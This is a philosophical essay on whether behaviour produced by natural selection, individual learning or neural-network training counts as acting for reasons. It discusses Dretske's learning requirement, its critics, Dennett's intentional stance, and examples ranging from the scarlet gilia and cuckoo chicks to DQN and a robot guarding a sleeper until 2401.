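# Whether behaviour shaped by evolution or training counts as acting for reasons

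## Reasons, functions and the cases in dispute

To act for a reason is to do something in light of a consideration that seems to favour it. A man who sees dark clouds and picks up an umbrella acts for a reason. When he shivers at the bus stop, the shivering has a cause and usefully warms him, but he does not shiver for any reason of his own. Much animal behaviour is harder to classify. It benefits the animal and suits the circumstances, yet the animal never worked out what it is good for, and in many cases never learned the behaviour at all. Whether such behaviour counts as acting for reasons became disputed in the 1980s, largely through the American philosophers Fred Dretske and Daniel Dennett. Machine learning has since added a new kind of case, networks that perform well because an automatic process adjusted them until they did, without anyone writing down how they should behave.

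Part of the difficulty is that philosophers have tended to take human intentional action as their model, as Pacherie (2026) observes in *Agency*, and it is hard to work back from there to a positive account of anything simpler. We also have to clarify what "reason" means before we can ask whether birds act for reasons.

### Three senses of "reason"

Suppose a tax on sugary drinks would reduce child obesity. That fact counts in favour of the tax, and philosophers call such a fact a *normative reason*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), which uses this example, adds a corrupt finance minister who introduces the tax because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The effect on obesity still favours the tax, but the reason for which she acted is the benefit to the company. A *reason for which* is a consideration the agent acts on, also called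 the agent's reason or the motivating reason.

A *reason why* is anything that explains a piece of behaviour, whether or not the agent has any view of it. *Do Robots Act for Reasons?* (Sandis, 2021) gives the example of someone who oversleeps and misses a lecture. The oversleeping is a reason why the person was absent, but not a reason for which they stayed away, because they did not consider it and decide to miss the lecture because of it. Oversleeping could be a reason for which someone acts, as when a person who keeps oversleeping sees a doctor about it.

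Shakespeare's Othello illustrates the difference between all three senses. Othello kills his wife Desdemona because Iago has persuaded him that she is unfaithful. The reason for which he kills her is her supposed infidelity. The reason why he kills her, or one of them, is that he believes in it. Nothing favours the killing, since she is innocent and infidelity would hardly be a reason for murder anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues from such cases that an agent's reasons are usually facts or supposed facts about the world, since Othello thinks about Desdemona when he deliberates, not about his own state of mind. Most accounts also require the agent to grasp the consideration in some way, at least by believing it. A human adult can easily meet this condition, but whether a newly hatched bird acts for reasons may depend entirely on whether it can do so.

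### Having a reason and acting on it

A person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. Someone might have two reasons to vacuum the house at seven in the morning: there will be no time later, and the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour. They may be aware of both reasons and still act on only one. Donald Davidson made this distinction central to the theory of action in his 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes". In the passage that Speaks (2004) quotes in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, acting for a reason requires that "the agent performed the action because he had the reason", so the reason has to explain the action as well as fit it.

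Davidson took that "because" to be causal. He held that the agent's reason consists of a desire or other favourable attitude towards some kind of action, and a belief that this act is of that kind, which together cause the act. His main argument for this, according to Speaks, was that no real alternative accounts for the "because". Most philosophers no longer identify reasons with mental states, partly because of cases like Othello's, but they can still require that the reason explain the act.

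Causation alone is not enough, as Davidson himself later showed. A climber is holding another man on a rope, wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief cause the very movement that would satisfy the desire, yet he does not let go intentionally. For an action to be intentional, the desire and belief must cause it in the right way, which has proved hard to specify. Much of the dispute about evolved and learned behaviour can be read as an argument over what the right way is for creatures that do not deliberate.

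### Selection, learning, training and function

An explanation of behaviour can cite two kinds of cause. The *triggering cause* is the event that starts the behaviour, and the *structuring cause* is whatever set the system up to respond to that event with that behaviour. In a robot, Sandis notes, facts about the surroundings trigger the behaviour, and the programming is the structuring cause. Natural selection, learning and training are all structuring causes.

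Natural selection requires that members of a population differ, that their offspring inherit those differences, and that the differences affect how many offspring each member leaves. Traits that help their bearers reproduce then become more common over generations. This changes the population without changing any individual's traits. Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, stresses that no step of the process involves a representation of what a trait is good for. He adds that the results still have an intelligible point. For example, hearts exist because they circulate blood, not because of their rhythm.

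Learning is a change in an individual's dispositions caused by its own experience. A rat that presses a lever, gets food and then presses more often has learned. The rat itself experienced the consequences that changed its behaviour, whereas in natural selection the consequences fell on ancestors and their less successful rivals. Heredity also shapes what an animal can learn and how, and very little behaviour is purely the product of either natural selection or learning.

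Training automatically adjusts an artificial network's weights, the numerical settings that determine its output for each input, to improve its score on a task. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, describes two main forms. In supervised learning, the network produces an output and receives the correct answer for that input, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct answer more likely next time. AlexNet, an image classifier, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories this way. In reinforcement learning, the network receives a numerical reward instead of the correct answer. The reward may arrive many steps after the output that led to it, and each output affects the next input. A network called DQN learned to play Atari video games this way, with the pixels on the screen as its input and the changing game score as its reward.

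The last notion is *selected function*, the effect for which selection or a similar process kept a trait. The heart's selected function is to pump blood, not to make a thumping sound, although it does both. Functions set a standard, because a thing can have a function and fail to perform it, as a stopped heart does. *Normativity without Artifice* (Bauer 2007) gives the example of the male American alligator's water dance, which has the function of courting females even when it attracts none.

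An effect can keep a thing in existence without being its function. A leak in a gas hose may persist because the gas poisons everyone who comes to mend it, but poisoning them is not the leak's function. One response, which Butlin takes from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, is to specify which processes create functions and to include learning from feedback alongside natural selection. On that view, a learned habit can have a selected function too. Some philosophers doubt whether natural functions literally exist. Bauer quotes William James, who thought that survival becomes a standard only when an onlooker treats it as one. Even those who accept natural functions agree that having one is not enough to make a thing an agent, since hearts have functions but are not agents.

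### Four cases

The scarlet gilia is a wild plant whose flowers change colour around midsummer. According to Awkward Botany's *Year of Pollination*, early flowers are usually red, later ones are pink or sometimes white, and the main field study took place on Fern Mountain near Flagstaff, Arizona. Paige and Whitham, who carried it out, report in *Individual and population shifts in flower color by scarlet gilia* that the change coincides with the departure of the hummingbirds that pollinate the plant. The remaining pollinator, a hawkmoth, prefers paler flowers, and plants that changed colour reproduced more successfully than those that didn't. Some state inside the plant must change with the season and cause the flowers to change colour. Dretske used the gilia as an example of mere behaviour, something a living thing does that is not an action, and hardly anyone would say the plant has thoughts.

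The cuckoo chick hatches in the nest of another species and almost at once finds the other eggs and tries to roll them out, which removes its future competitors for the foster parents' care. It has had no opportunity to learn this, and Dennett, who brought the case into the debate, thinks the chick has no idea what the behaviour achieves. Unlike the gilia, the chick has senses and a brain, and it directs its efforts at particular objects.

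The third case, which Butlin uses to set out Dretske's theory, is a bird that learns to peck red pellets. The bird's visual system already goes into a certain state when red pellets are in view, so the state is an *indicator*, an internal state that reliably occurs when some condition holds in the surroundings. At first the state has no special influence on pecking. As it explores, the bird pecks at various things and finds that the red pellets taste good. A connection then forms between the visual state and the movements of pecking and eating, and from then on the bird eats red pellets selectively. The connection formed partly because the state occurred when red pellets were present. If it had occurred with gravel instead, the bird would not have developed the habit.

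The case of the frozen network arises because engineers sometimes train a game-playing network such as DQN to a certain level and then fix its weights. The network keeps playing, and its moves still depend on what is on the screen. As with the bird, the consequences of its own past outputs shaped what it does, but it can no longer learn from wins or losses. Butlin still counts it as an agent because its outputs come from a process of the right kind. He also points out that anyone who defines an agent by its capacity to learn would have to say that the network stopped being one when the engineers fixed its weights.

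### Three questions in place of one

The question of whether the cuckoo chick acts for a reason combines at least three questions, and people who seem to disagree are sometimes answering different ones.

*Is there a reason for the behaviour?* If this means a reason why, the answer is yes in all four cases, since any event with an explanation has one. Whether there is a reason that favours the behaviour is less settled. On the standard picture, only agents can have normative reasons to do one thing rather than another. Watkins (2025), in *Reasons for Non-Agents*, argues that this is false, and that there are reasons for a smoke detector to sound when exposed to smoke and for a Venus flytrap to close on its prey. If that is right, the gilia presumably has a reason to turn pale. But it might not turn pale *for* that reason, just as the corrupt minister does not act for the sake of children's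 health.

*Does what an inner state represents explain the behaviour?* The *content* of a state is what it represents, which determines when the state is correct or mistaken. A state with content can cause behaviour through its physical properties alone, in which case the content makes no difference to the behaviour. Davidson distinguished having a reason from acting because of it, and the same distinction applies to content. As Dretske writes in a line Bauer quotes, "The thinking must explain the doing." In the gilia, the state that tracks the season causes the colour change. Whether that state represents anything, and whether its content would help explain the change if it did, are separate questions.

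*Is the reason the agent's own?* Even if a state in the chick's brain represents the eggs, and this explains the pushing, getting rid of competitors may not be the *chick's* reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an example adapted from Warren Quinn, in which a man turns on a radio simply because he is disposed to, and sees nothing good about doing so. He does not seem to act for a reason, even though he moves deliberately and knows what a radio is. Philosophers disagree about how much more he would need. According to *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, someone who acts for reasons is aware of them as reasons, and that awareness helps cause the act. This would rule out most animals, perhaps all. Hurley requires less in *Making Sense of Animals*, arguing that an animal without concepts can have reasons of its own, though these may be available to it only in particular contexts.

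Four main positions have grown up around these questions.

Dretske holds that an inner state's content explains behaviour only when the individual learned the behaviour partly because of what the state indicates. On this view, the red-pellet bird acts for a reason of its own, but the cuckoo chick and the gilia do not.

Dennett holds that evolution produces behaviour with a good rationale that nobody, including the animal, has ever represented. He calls such a rationale free-floating. In his view, the rationale can also belong to the animal to varying degrees, with the cuckoo chick near the low end and a calculating human murderer near the high end.

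Teleosemantics is a family of theories, associated mainly with Ruth Millikan, that derive the content of inner states from functions, usually functions acquired through selection. Its defenders can therefore say that an unlearned state represents something and can be mistaken. Whether that is enough for acting on a reason is a further question.

A last group holds that whether an agent acts for reasons depends on what it can do now, whatever process produced that capacity. Its members disagree about which capacity counts. The proposals range from adjusting behaviour when its outcome loses its value to grasping a reason as a reason.

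## Dretske's view that only learning makes a reason explain behaviour

Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, introduce Dretske's book *Explaining Behavior* (1988) with the example of Fred, who walks from the living room to the kitchen because he wants a beer and thinks there is one in the fridge. Signals from his brain make his leg muscles contract, and a sufficiently good neuroscientist could presumably explain every movement without mentioning what he wants or thinks. Dretske wanted to know what Fred's reasons still explain if neuroscience can explain all his movements.

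Kim (1991), in *Dretske on how reasons explain behavior*, points out that Dretske, like Davidson, thought that reasons explain behaviour by causing it. But Dretske also wanted a reason's meaning to make a difference to what it causes. A soprano's high notes can shatter a glass, but the glass would have shattered even if her words had meant nothing. A belief might likewise move someone's legs regardless of what it is about. Dretske rejected any theory of meaning with that result. In a passage from 1989 that Bij de Weg quotes in *Dretske and the causality of reasons*, he writes that if beliefs and desires were not causally relevant to behaviour, he would "fail to see why it would be worth having them".

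There are two worries about whether reasons can explain behaviour. One is that a complete neural explanation leaves reasons with nothing to explain. The other is that what a brain state means depends partly on things outside the head, whereas its power to move muscles seems to depend only on what is inside. Dretske compared this with a vending machine, which responds to a coin's size and shape, not its monetary value. According to *Dretske on Explaining Behavior* (Ludwig, 1993), Dretske conceded in 1991 that he had not clearly separated the two worries in his book, and agreed that his account should mainly address the one about meaning.

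### Behaviour as a process

Dretske distinguished behaviour from bodily movement. If someone moves a rat's paw, the rat has not done anything, but when the rat presses a lever, something inside it causes the movement. Dretske therefore identified behaviour with the whole process of an inner state C causing a bodily movement M. On this view, asking why the rat pressed the lever means asking why C caused M, which is a different question from why its paw went down. Ludwig, who rejects most of what follows, thinks Dretske was right to stress this distinction, since a person's arm can rise without the person raising it.

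A process like this can have both a triggering cause and a structuring cause. Lockery and Stich imagine sitting in a friend's house on a warming day when the garage door opens. The triggering explanation is that the heat bent a metal strip in the thermostat, which closed a circuit and started the motor. However much physical detail one adds to this explanation, it doesn't show why anyone would connect a thermostat to a garage door. A structuring explanation would give the reason for the connection, which may be to cool the house, to let the dog out in warm weather, or to play a joke.

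Dretske thought that when we ask for someone's reasons, we are always asking for a structuring cause. He still held this view years later in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (Dretske, 2004), where he compares behaviour to the movement of a computer cursor. Moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement, and the hardware and programming explain why moving the mouse has that effect. In the same way, he argues, biological events can trigger behaviour while facts about what inner states represent are its structuring causes.

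This distinction alone does not protect reasons from neuroscience. As Ludwig points out, a neuroscientist can also give structuring explanations, such as an account of how the connections between a rat's nerve cells changed during training. Dretske therefore had to show that what C indicates also helps explain how those connections changed.

### How an indicator becomes a belief

In the example of the bird that learns to eat red pellets, C is the visual state that indicates red pellets. According to Ludwig, Dretske made clear in 1990 that, given certain background conditions, the probability of the indicated condition must be one when the indicator occurs. Indication in this sense is common. For example, a wide ring in a tree trunk indicates a year of vigorous growth and, in a dry place, a year of good rain. An indicator cannot be mistaken, because nothing can indicate a condition that is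 absent. Since beliefs can be mistaken, indicating red pellets is not enough to make C a belief.

When the bird pecks at red pellets, their good taste strengthens the connection between C, the inner state that indicates the pellets, and M, the pecking. Other inner states come and go regardless of pellets, so their connection to pecking isn't strengthened. Dretske says the reward *recruits* C as a cause of M, and it recruits C because of what C indicates.

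Recruitment gives C the function of indicating red pellets. If a red bead later sets off C, C fails to perform this function, and the bird mistakes the bead for a pellet. C now has content. Dretske took the idea that beliefs are maps by which we steer from Frank Ramsey and David Armstrong. C qualifies as a simple belief, or "proto-belief", because it now steers the bird and acquired that role through the information it carries.

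A good taste counts as a reward because the bird desires it. When a movement leads to this taste, the link between the movement and whatever indicator was active tends to get stronger. Dretske identified the desire for an outcome with this tendency for the outcome to reinforce. A bird without this tendency could have pecked at red pellets all morning without learning anything. Desire also affects whether an animal acts on what it has learned. Bij de Weg describes Dretske's example of a rat that has learned to press a bar for food but, on seeing the bar, presses it only if it is hungry.

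When we say that the bird pecks because it thinks a red pellet is there and wants the taste, Dretske can take this literally. The belief and the desire help explain why, in this bird, seeing red leads to pecking.

### Where the thermostat and the gilia fail

The curve of a thermostat's metal strip indicates the temperature, and an engineer connected the strip to the furnace for that reason. The strip therefore has the function of indicating temperature, and Stich (1990), in *Building Belief*, explains that Dretske accepted that it represents the temperature. But the beliefs and desires that explain the wiring belong to the engineer, who knew what the strip indicates and wanted a warm house. Neither the thermostat's behaviour nor the results of that behaviour ever changed what the strip was connected to.

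Butlin notes that in 1993 Dretske declared genuine artificial intelligence impossible, on the grounds that genuine intelligence must be a product of learning and nothing artificial can be. Butlin finds this surprising, because Dretske's own *Explaining Behavior* mentions learning in artificial neural networks.

The scarlet gilia, which Dretske discussed in "Machines, Plants and Animals" (1999), does not act for reasons on his view either, and it is the more interesting case because no engineer designed it. The plant's inner state indicates the season and turns the flowers pale, but this connection existed before its first flower opened. No gilia learned it by trying several colours and keeping the one that attracted hawkmoths. The botanists who studied the plant wrote that it changes colour "in order to" attract pollinators. Dretske objected, in a passage Bauer quotes, that the plants "would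 change color whether or not their behavior succeeded in attracting pollinators". A gilia in a sealed greenhouse would presumably still turn pale on schedule. The bird, by contrast, would never have formed its habit if red pellets had tasted foul from the start.

This remark is true of any single plant, but not of the gilia's ancestors. Given the reproductive advantage that Paige and Whitham found, past success with pollinators may well be part of why gilias change colour today. Dretske's remark shows that the results of a plant's own behaviour did not produce that behaviour, but it doesn't show why only the individual's own results should count. Dennett objected in 1991 that evolution or design might establish the connection just as well. One reply is that plants and thermostats would then be agents. Butlin calls this reply unsatisfying, and it does look like choosing the condition to get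 the desired verdict.

Bauer points out that Dretske accepted, in his work on representation, that natural selection creates functions. He could therefore allow that the gilia's inner state has the function of indicating the season and still deny that this function makes the colour change something the plant does for a purpose.

Richardson (1996), in *Meaning, Functions, and the Promise of Indicator Semantics*, sets out a separate argument Dretske made for learning, which concerns how a state comes to represent one thing rather than another. Certain bacteria in northern oceans carry a magnetic sensor that turns them towards magnetic north. This takes them down into deeper water, away from the oxygen-rich surface water that would kill them. If someone holds a magnet nearby, a bacterium can follow it up to the surface and die. Nothing about the bacterium seems to settle whether its sensor misrepresented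 where the safe water lay or correctly represented the direction of the magnetic field.

Suppose the bacterium also had a light sensor that drove the same escape movement. Then neither magnetism nor light would be necessary for the movement, and Dretske suggests that the inner state would represent the harmful water that both indicate. A critic could still say that it represents "light or magnetism". Dretske answers that an animal capable of learning by association can keep adding new warning signs. The list of signs changes while the content presumably stays the same, so the content cannot be the list. Richardson concludes that any living thing with meaningful inner states must be able to learn.

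Even if this argument is right, it gives us a reason to require only that the animal can learn, while Dretske needs it to have learned the particular behaviour. An animal could hatch with a danger state already connected to fleeing, and later learn new signs of danger. Since it can learn, its danger state has a definite content on this argument, but the animal never learned to flee from danger.

### One belief, many acts

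The bird's belief about red pellets leads only to pecking, but a human belief rarely leads to just one kind of behaviour. Ludwig gives the example of someone who comes to believe that another person has insulted them. A timid person may do nothing, while a quick-tempered one may return the insult, throw a punch, or start planning to embarrass the other person in public. The same person might react differently to the same belief a week later because their other beliefs, desires and habits have changed.

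This is a problem for Dretske because, on his account, C gets its content by being recruited to cause a particular movement M. The content can then help to explain why C causes M. But if C later causes some other movement, how it came to cause M is irrelevant to explaining that movement. Most of what people do on the basis of their beliefs seems to involve movements that the beliefs were not recruited to cause.

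Dretske has part of an answer. In his view, the belief C leads to M only if the right desire is also present, which is why the well-fed rat ignores the bar. According to Lockery and Stich, he also thought that human beliefs differ from those of much simpler animals mainly because humans have many more of them, in far richer networks. This explains how a belief can sometimes lead to M and sometimes to nothing, but not how it can lead to something the person has never done before.

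Ludwig suggests a repair on Dretske's behalf, that learning might recruit C to play a *role* in which it causes different movements depending on what other states are present. He then doubts that reward could do this. Rewards work through what reaches the body, such as a taste, and their effect is the same whatever distant state of affairs C indicates. It is therefore puzzling how they could fit C for a role that depends on its content and on the contents of all the states it might combine with. Ludwig says it is not clear that there is any coherent substitute for simple reinforcement. This is a good challenge, but it does not show that no richer kind of learning could meet it.

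The objection does not apply to the bird, which does what reward taught it to do. But the strict learning requirement fails for people. Someone who has never climbed out of a window may do so because they believe the stairs are on fire. No reward ever connected that belief with that movement, yet the person is clearly acting for a reason. Dretske's defenders could require only that the person acquired the relevant beliefs and desires through learning, even if the act is new. But they would then need a further argument that none of those beliefs and desires could be inborn.

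### Whether content comes too late

Ludwig's deeper objection, which applies even to the bird, is that C's content cannot explain how C came to cause pecking. Before the training, C indicates red pellets but has no content, and by the time it has content, it already causes pecking. C came to cause pecking because it indicated red pellets, which it did before it represented anything.

Ludwig makes this precise by putting Dretske's definition of content into Dretske's explanation of behaviour. On the definition, C represents red pellets if and only if C causes some movement because it indicated red pellets. The argument then runs:

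1. C causes pecking because C represents red pellets. (This is Dretske's explanation.)
2. So C causes pecking because (C causes some movement because it indicated red pellets).
3. Whatever explains why C causes pecking also explains why C causes some movement.
4. So C causes some movement because (C causes some movement because it indicated red pellets).

Ludwig calls a sentence like the last one nonsense. If the part in brackets is true, C causes some movement because it indicated red pellets, and that is the whole explanation. The fact that this is the explanation did not also help to build the connection. Similarly, a frayed wire may explain why a house burned down, but the fact that the house burned down because of the wire did not help to burn it.

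Dretske could avoid this by saying that C represents red pellets simply because it indicated them in the past. But anything that has existed for a while has indicated something, so nearly everything would have content, even tree stumps. Dretske introduced recruitment to rule that out. Ludwig concludes that Dretske faces a dilemma, because on his account content can explain behaviour only if almost everything has it.

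Dretske answered an earlier version of the paper at a conference in 1991. He said that content matters to the explanation because it identifies the features that did the causing. For example, if we learn that the redness of a man's skin is sunburn, we learn why it is red. Being sunburn did not cause the redness, but redness counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it. Likewise, when we learn that C represents red pellets, we learn that C's earlier connection with red pellets gave it control of pecking.

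Ludwig finds the reply implausible. He asks why, if content only points to past indication, we shouldn't mention that indication directly. He also thinks the reply abandons the aim of showing that reasons are causally relevant to behaviour. Ludwig seems right about that, at least if we hold Dretske to what he had written in 1989. Dretske later moved some way in this direction. In *Mental Causation* (1999), he argues that reasons do not cause the behaviour they explain, but the 2004 paper says that representational facts can be structuring causes. Perhaps he meant in 1999 only that reasons don't trigger behaviour, which would make the two statements consistent, but Ludwig's objection was to the structuring claim and would still apply.

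Lynne Rudder Baker made a closely related objection, that Dretske's theory is circular. Richardson defends the theory but concedes that she is right about the original version, and he proposes a modified one based on what he calls a "standby function". Any such repair has to give the internal state C its function before C begins to control the movement, and explain where that function came from.

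Hofmann and Schulte (2014), in *The structuring causes of behavior*, extend the same criticism. They argue that if facts about meaning are to be the structuring causes of behaviour, Dretske has to count meanings as different where we would ordinarily count them as the same. They then argue that even facts about these finely divided meanings are not the structuring causes, because facts about information are better candidates. This is close to Ludwig's conclusion, but they go further and hold that the real structuring causes are facts about *co-instantiation*, the presence of two conditions together, rather than facts about information.

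On each of the bird's first successful pecks, C was active, a red pellet was there, and a good taste followed, which was enough to strengthen the connection. C carries information about red pellets only if it also would not have occurred without one. But what would have happened without a pellet could not affect the bird's brain. If the match between C and red pellets had been a run of luck, the same pecks would have strengthened the connection just as much.

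This seems to me the hardest objection for Dretske to answer, because it grants him almost everything about how learning works.

 The 2004 paper contains no reply to it, since it restates the claim that Hofmann and Schulte later attacked.

Both versions of the problem apply to evolution as much as to learning. If a state gets its content by being recruited, whether through reward or natural selection, that content can't explain the recruitment, because the state didn't have it beforehand. The problem therefore doesn't support the view that the cuckoo chick acts for a reason. But Dretske required learning because he thought it lets content explain what an individual does, and the problem undercuts that reason. If content never explains this, then meaning doesn't explain the behaviour of either the bird or the gilia, although their connections still arose differently.

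### Sea slugs, birds and people

Dretske's account also makes assumptions about the brain, and Lockery and Stich checked them against what neuroscientists knew in 1989. Their best evidence came from *Aplysia*, a sea slug that withdraws its gill when something touches its siphon, a fleshy spout. Sensory neurons in the siphon connect directly to the motor neurons that withdraw the gill. Experimenters paired activity in one siphon neuron with a shock to the tail. Afterwards that neuron produced a stronger withdrawal, but a neuron they had not paired with the shock did not. They traced the change to the connection between the sensory and motor neurons.

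This looks very much like recruitment. Each sensory neuron indicates touch at a particular place, and the shock strengthens the connection of the neuron that indicated the relevant touch. The training strengthened an existing connection rather than building a new one, but Lockery and Stich don't think this is a problem for Dretske, because what matters is why this connection grew stronger and another did not.

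The experiment supports Dretske's account of belief more than his account of acting for a purpose, which involves desire. He treats a desire as a tendency for a movement's outcome to reinforce that movement. The slug was classically conditioned, so the reinforcing shock followed the touch whatever the slug did and was not an outcome of its movement. The experiment also shows how little Dretske's account requires for belief. On that account, a trained sea slug has a proto-belief about its siphon, even though a cuckoo chick pushing its first egg has no belief that explains the pushing.

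It is hard to say what such a proto-belief would be about. In Dretske's example, a bird eats monarch butterflies, finds them foul, and learns to avoid them. It also avoids viceroys, which look like monarchs but taste fine, and some monarchs are harmless too. The state that makes the bird turn away could therefore represent monarchs, noxious monarchs, or both monarchs and viceroys. Dretske answered that, of all the things C indicates, it represents the one that explains its recruitment. Lockery and Stich argue that this must be noxious monarchs, since only they tasted foul. But suppose a rat gets food for pressing a lever on only some of the occasions when a light is on. By the same reasoning, its inner state would represent only the flashes when pressing brought food, whereas the rat has surely learned about the light. If C instead represents whatever triggers it, it can never misrepresent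 anything.

Stich adds a case in which even indication becomes unclear. Monarchs live throughout a region, while viceroys are common at one end and thin out to none at the other. The bird's inner state indicates only "monarch or viceroy" where viceroys are plentiful, and indicates monarchs where there are none. Somewhere in between, there is no fact about which it indicates, and so no fact about whether a bird that avoids a rare viceroy has made a mistake. Dretske's strict standard from 1990 doesn't obviously help, because it applies relative to background conditions, and the question is how much of the region to count as background.

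Stich raises a similar doubt with an example that doesn't involve mimics. A dog, Fido, has an owner, Clyde, who beats him when drunk. Clyde fumbles with the lock on those nights, and Fido learns to hide in the basement when he hears the fumbling. Fido's inner state indicates the sound, Clyde's drunkenness, his nasty mood and the coming beating, and Stich cannot see what makes it the state's function to indicate one of these rather than another. Dretske replied in the same 1990 symposium. Richardson is sympathetic to Dretske's theory but judges the reply inadequate and offers his own analysis of functions.

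Human beliefs are much more specific than this. Oedipus believed that it would be good to marry Jocasta but not that it would be good to marry his mother, although Jocasta was his mother. Lockery and Stich conclude that Dretske has described only the crudest sort of belief, which is a poor model of human belief but a promising start on explaining animal behaviour. They leave it to further research whether explaining animal behaviour requires notions like belief and misrepresentation. Their objections show that this kind of learning is not enough for a belief like Oedipus's, but they don't show that a creature could have such a belief without learning.

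Dennis Stampe raised a doubt about Dretske's account in 1990. As Ludwig reports it, an explanation in terms of reasons must show both why the behaviour occurred and what could be said for it from the agent's point of view. Dretske may have done only the first. Past rewards explain why the bird pecks when it sees red, but they do not obviously make pecking sensible from the bird's point of view. The account so far does not require the bird to expect a good taste, or to connect pecking with getting one. If an act is reasonable only when the agent has such an expectation or makes such a connection, learning the habit is only part of what the bird needs.

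Bij de Weg makes a similar complaint based on Dutch. Dretske wrote that saying a thermostat turned on the furnace because the temperature fell is like saying a duke stood up because the queen entered. Dutch has one word for "because" that suits the thermostat and another that suits the duke, and Bij de Weg argues that neither can replace the other. This difference is weak evidence that reasons are not causes, since a language can have separate words for two kinds of cause. It does suggest that we expect something from the duke's explanation that we don't expect from the thermostat's, and Dretske does not identify it when he discusses structuring causes.

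Lockery and Stich criticise Dretske, but they agree with him that a complete description of an animal's nervous system would not explain why one rat presses the lever when the light comes on and its identical twin does not. We would have to know what happened to each rat, and in what surroundings. The case for requiring learning is strongest in examples like this, where two animals of the same kind behave differently because their own actions had different results. The cuckoo chick has no such history, because the events that explain why it pushes when it feels an egg happened to other cuckoos long before it hatched.

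## Dennett's view that evolution supplies reasons nobody has thought of

Dennett thinks there is a reason why the cuckoo chick pushes eggs out of the nest, even though the chick is unaware of it. He also thinks the chick differs only in degree from a person who acts for reasons. Both claims rest on his account of what it takes to have beliefs and desires.

### Predicting a system by treating it as rational

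An engineer could in principle use the physics of an alarm clock's parts to predict when it will ring. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, calls this the *physical stance*. Most people instead take the *design stance*, assuming the clock will do what its makers designed it to do. They can then tell when it will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. If the clock is filled with liquid helium, this assumption fails, and predicting what the clock will do requires the physical stance.

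Often the only practical way to predict what a person, animal or chess computer will do is to take the *intentional stance*, which means treating it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given what it has had the chance to learn, and what it ought to want, given its interests. Then we predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. For example, someone playing against a chess computer can expect it not to take a knight if that would mean losing a rook, without knowing anything about its program.

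Dennett holds that having beliefs is simply being a system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and in detail. This seems to count too many things as believers. A lectern, for example, stays put, just as a rational agent would if it believed it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to stay there. Dennett excludes the lectern because the stance predicts nothing about it that we didn't already know.

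The philosopher Robert Nozick raised a harder objection. He imagined Martians so good at physics that they could predict everything people do from the motions of particles. They would have no use for the intentional stance, so perhaps people have beliefs only from the point of view of less clever observers. Dennett answers that the Martians would be missing something real. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians can predict exactly how his fingers will move on the phone. But countless other movements, or the same order from a different broker, would have had the same effect on the market. Only someone who thinks of all these possibilities as orders for shares, placed by people who want them, can see what they have in common.

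On this account, a belief can be more or less definite. A thermostat's inner state concerns the temperature of a room only because someone connected it to a boiler. If they had connected it to a water tank, the same device could have regulated the water level. Someone could then add a camera to spot shivering occupants, enough knowledge of geography to expect cold in Winnipeg in December, and the ability to buy fuel. Each addition makes it harder to use the device for anything except heating, until its states have, for practical purposes, only one interpretation. Dennett sees no point in looking for the step at which the device goes from acting as if it had beliefs to really having them.

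### A coin-tester in Panama

Many philosophers think there must be such a step, or that no machine could take it. Philosophers call being about something *intentionality*. A map is about a city because people make it and use it to represent the city, so its intentionality derives from theirs. In his 1988 paper, Dennett recalls discovering that Jerry Fodor, John Searle and Dretske all believed that human thoughts, by contrast, have *original intentionality*, meaning they are about things in their own right.

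Dennett starts his case with the coin-tester in an American drinks machine. The tester enters a state he calls Q when it accepts a quarter. A metal slug of the right size and weight can also put it into Q, but this counts as a mistake only because the machine's makers and owners want quarters. Nothing in the mechanism makes it a quarter-detector rather than a quarter-or-slug-detector.

Dennett then imagines that someone ships the machine to Panama. American mints struck the Panamanian quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 from the same stock as US quarters, and standard vending machines cannot tell them apart. Although the machine's insides haven't changed, Q correctly registers a quarter-balboa in Panama, and a US quarter fools the machine. Dennett thinks selection determines when Q's meaning changes. If the local Pepsi-Cola franchise holder chose the machine because it can detect quarter-balboas,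 then the first one it accepts is a correct detection. If the machine arrived by accident, its first acceptance means nothing, and Q acquires its new meaning only when somebody puts the machine to use.

Fodor and the others could accept all of this, because they thought talk of a machine's mistakes was only a manner of speaking. Dennett applies the same rules to people. Suppose a man called Jones, without knowing it, goes to a planet whose animals look just like horses but belong to another species. Believers in original intentionality expect there to be a fact, however hard to discover, about whether he wrongly thinks an animal he sees is a horse or rightly thinks it is one of the local animals. Dennett thinks there may be no such fact. In *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality* (1993), he explains that he picked a very simple device so that nobody would argue about what to say of it. His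 opponents then have to show which feature of a more complex system brings in a different principle.

### A robot built to last until 2401

Complexity itself is an obvious candidate, so Dennett's other machine is very complex. He imagines someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and arranges to lie unconscious in a capsule until 2401. The capsule needs power and protection until then. A fixed installation could not move out of the way if somebody decided to build a road through it, so the sleeper puts the capsule inside a giant robot. The robot must find energy, avoid danger, and compete or cooperate with other people's robots. Since the sleeper cannot foresee the details, the robot has to form its own plans. It might even go badly wrong, for example if another robot persuades it to abandon its mission.

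On the view Dennett opposes, the robot's plans have only derived intentionality, however sophisticated they become, because somebody built the robot to serve a purpose. Dennett argues that if the robot's origin makes its meanings derived, ours must be derived too. He borrows Richard Dawkins's picture of organisms as survival machines for their genes. The genes, like the sleeper, cannot act for themselves, and people can ignore the genes' interests just as the robot can abandon the sleeper. Dennett accepts that human meanings are derived. He thinks they are real, but that they derive from natural selection, which represents nothing.

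In a letter to Dennett, Dretske suggested that the robot's states could acquire meanings of their own once it had learned from experience, but could not have them when it was first switched on. Dennett replied, much as he had objected in 1991, that selection could give states such meanings just as well as learning could.

Von Bülow (2014), in *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances*, questions whether "derived" is the right word for human intentionality. A map gets its meaning from people who already mean something, but natural selection has no meanings to pass on, so human intentionality could be original in the modest sense that it does not come from anyone else's. This weakens the comparison with the robot, which, unlike us, had a maker with purposes.

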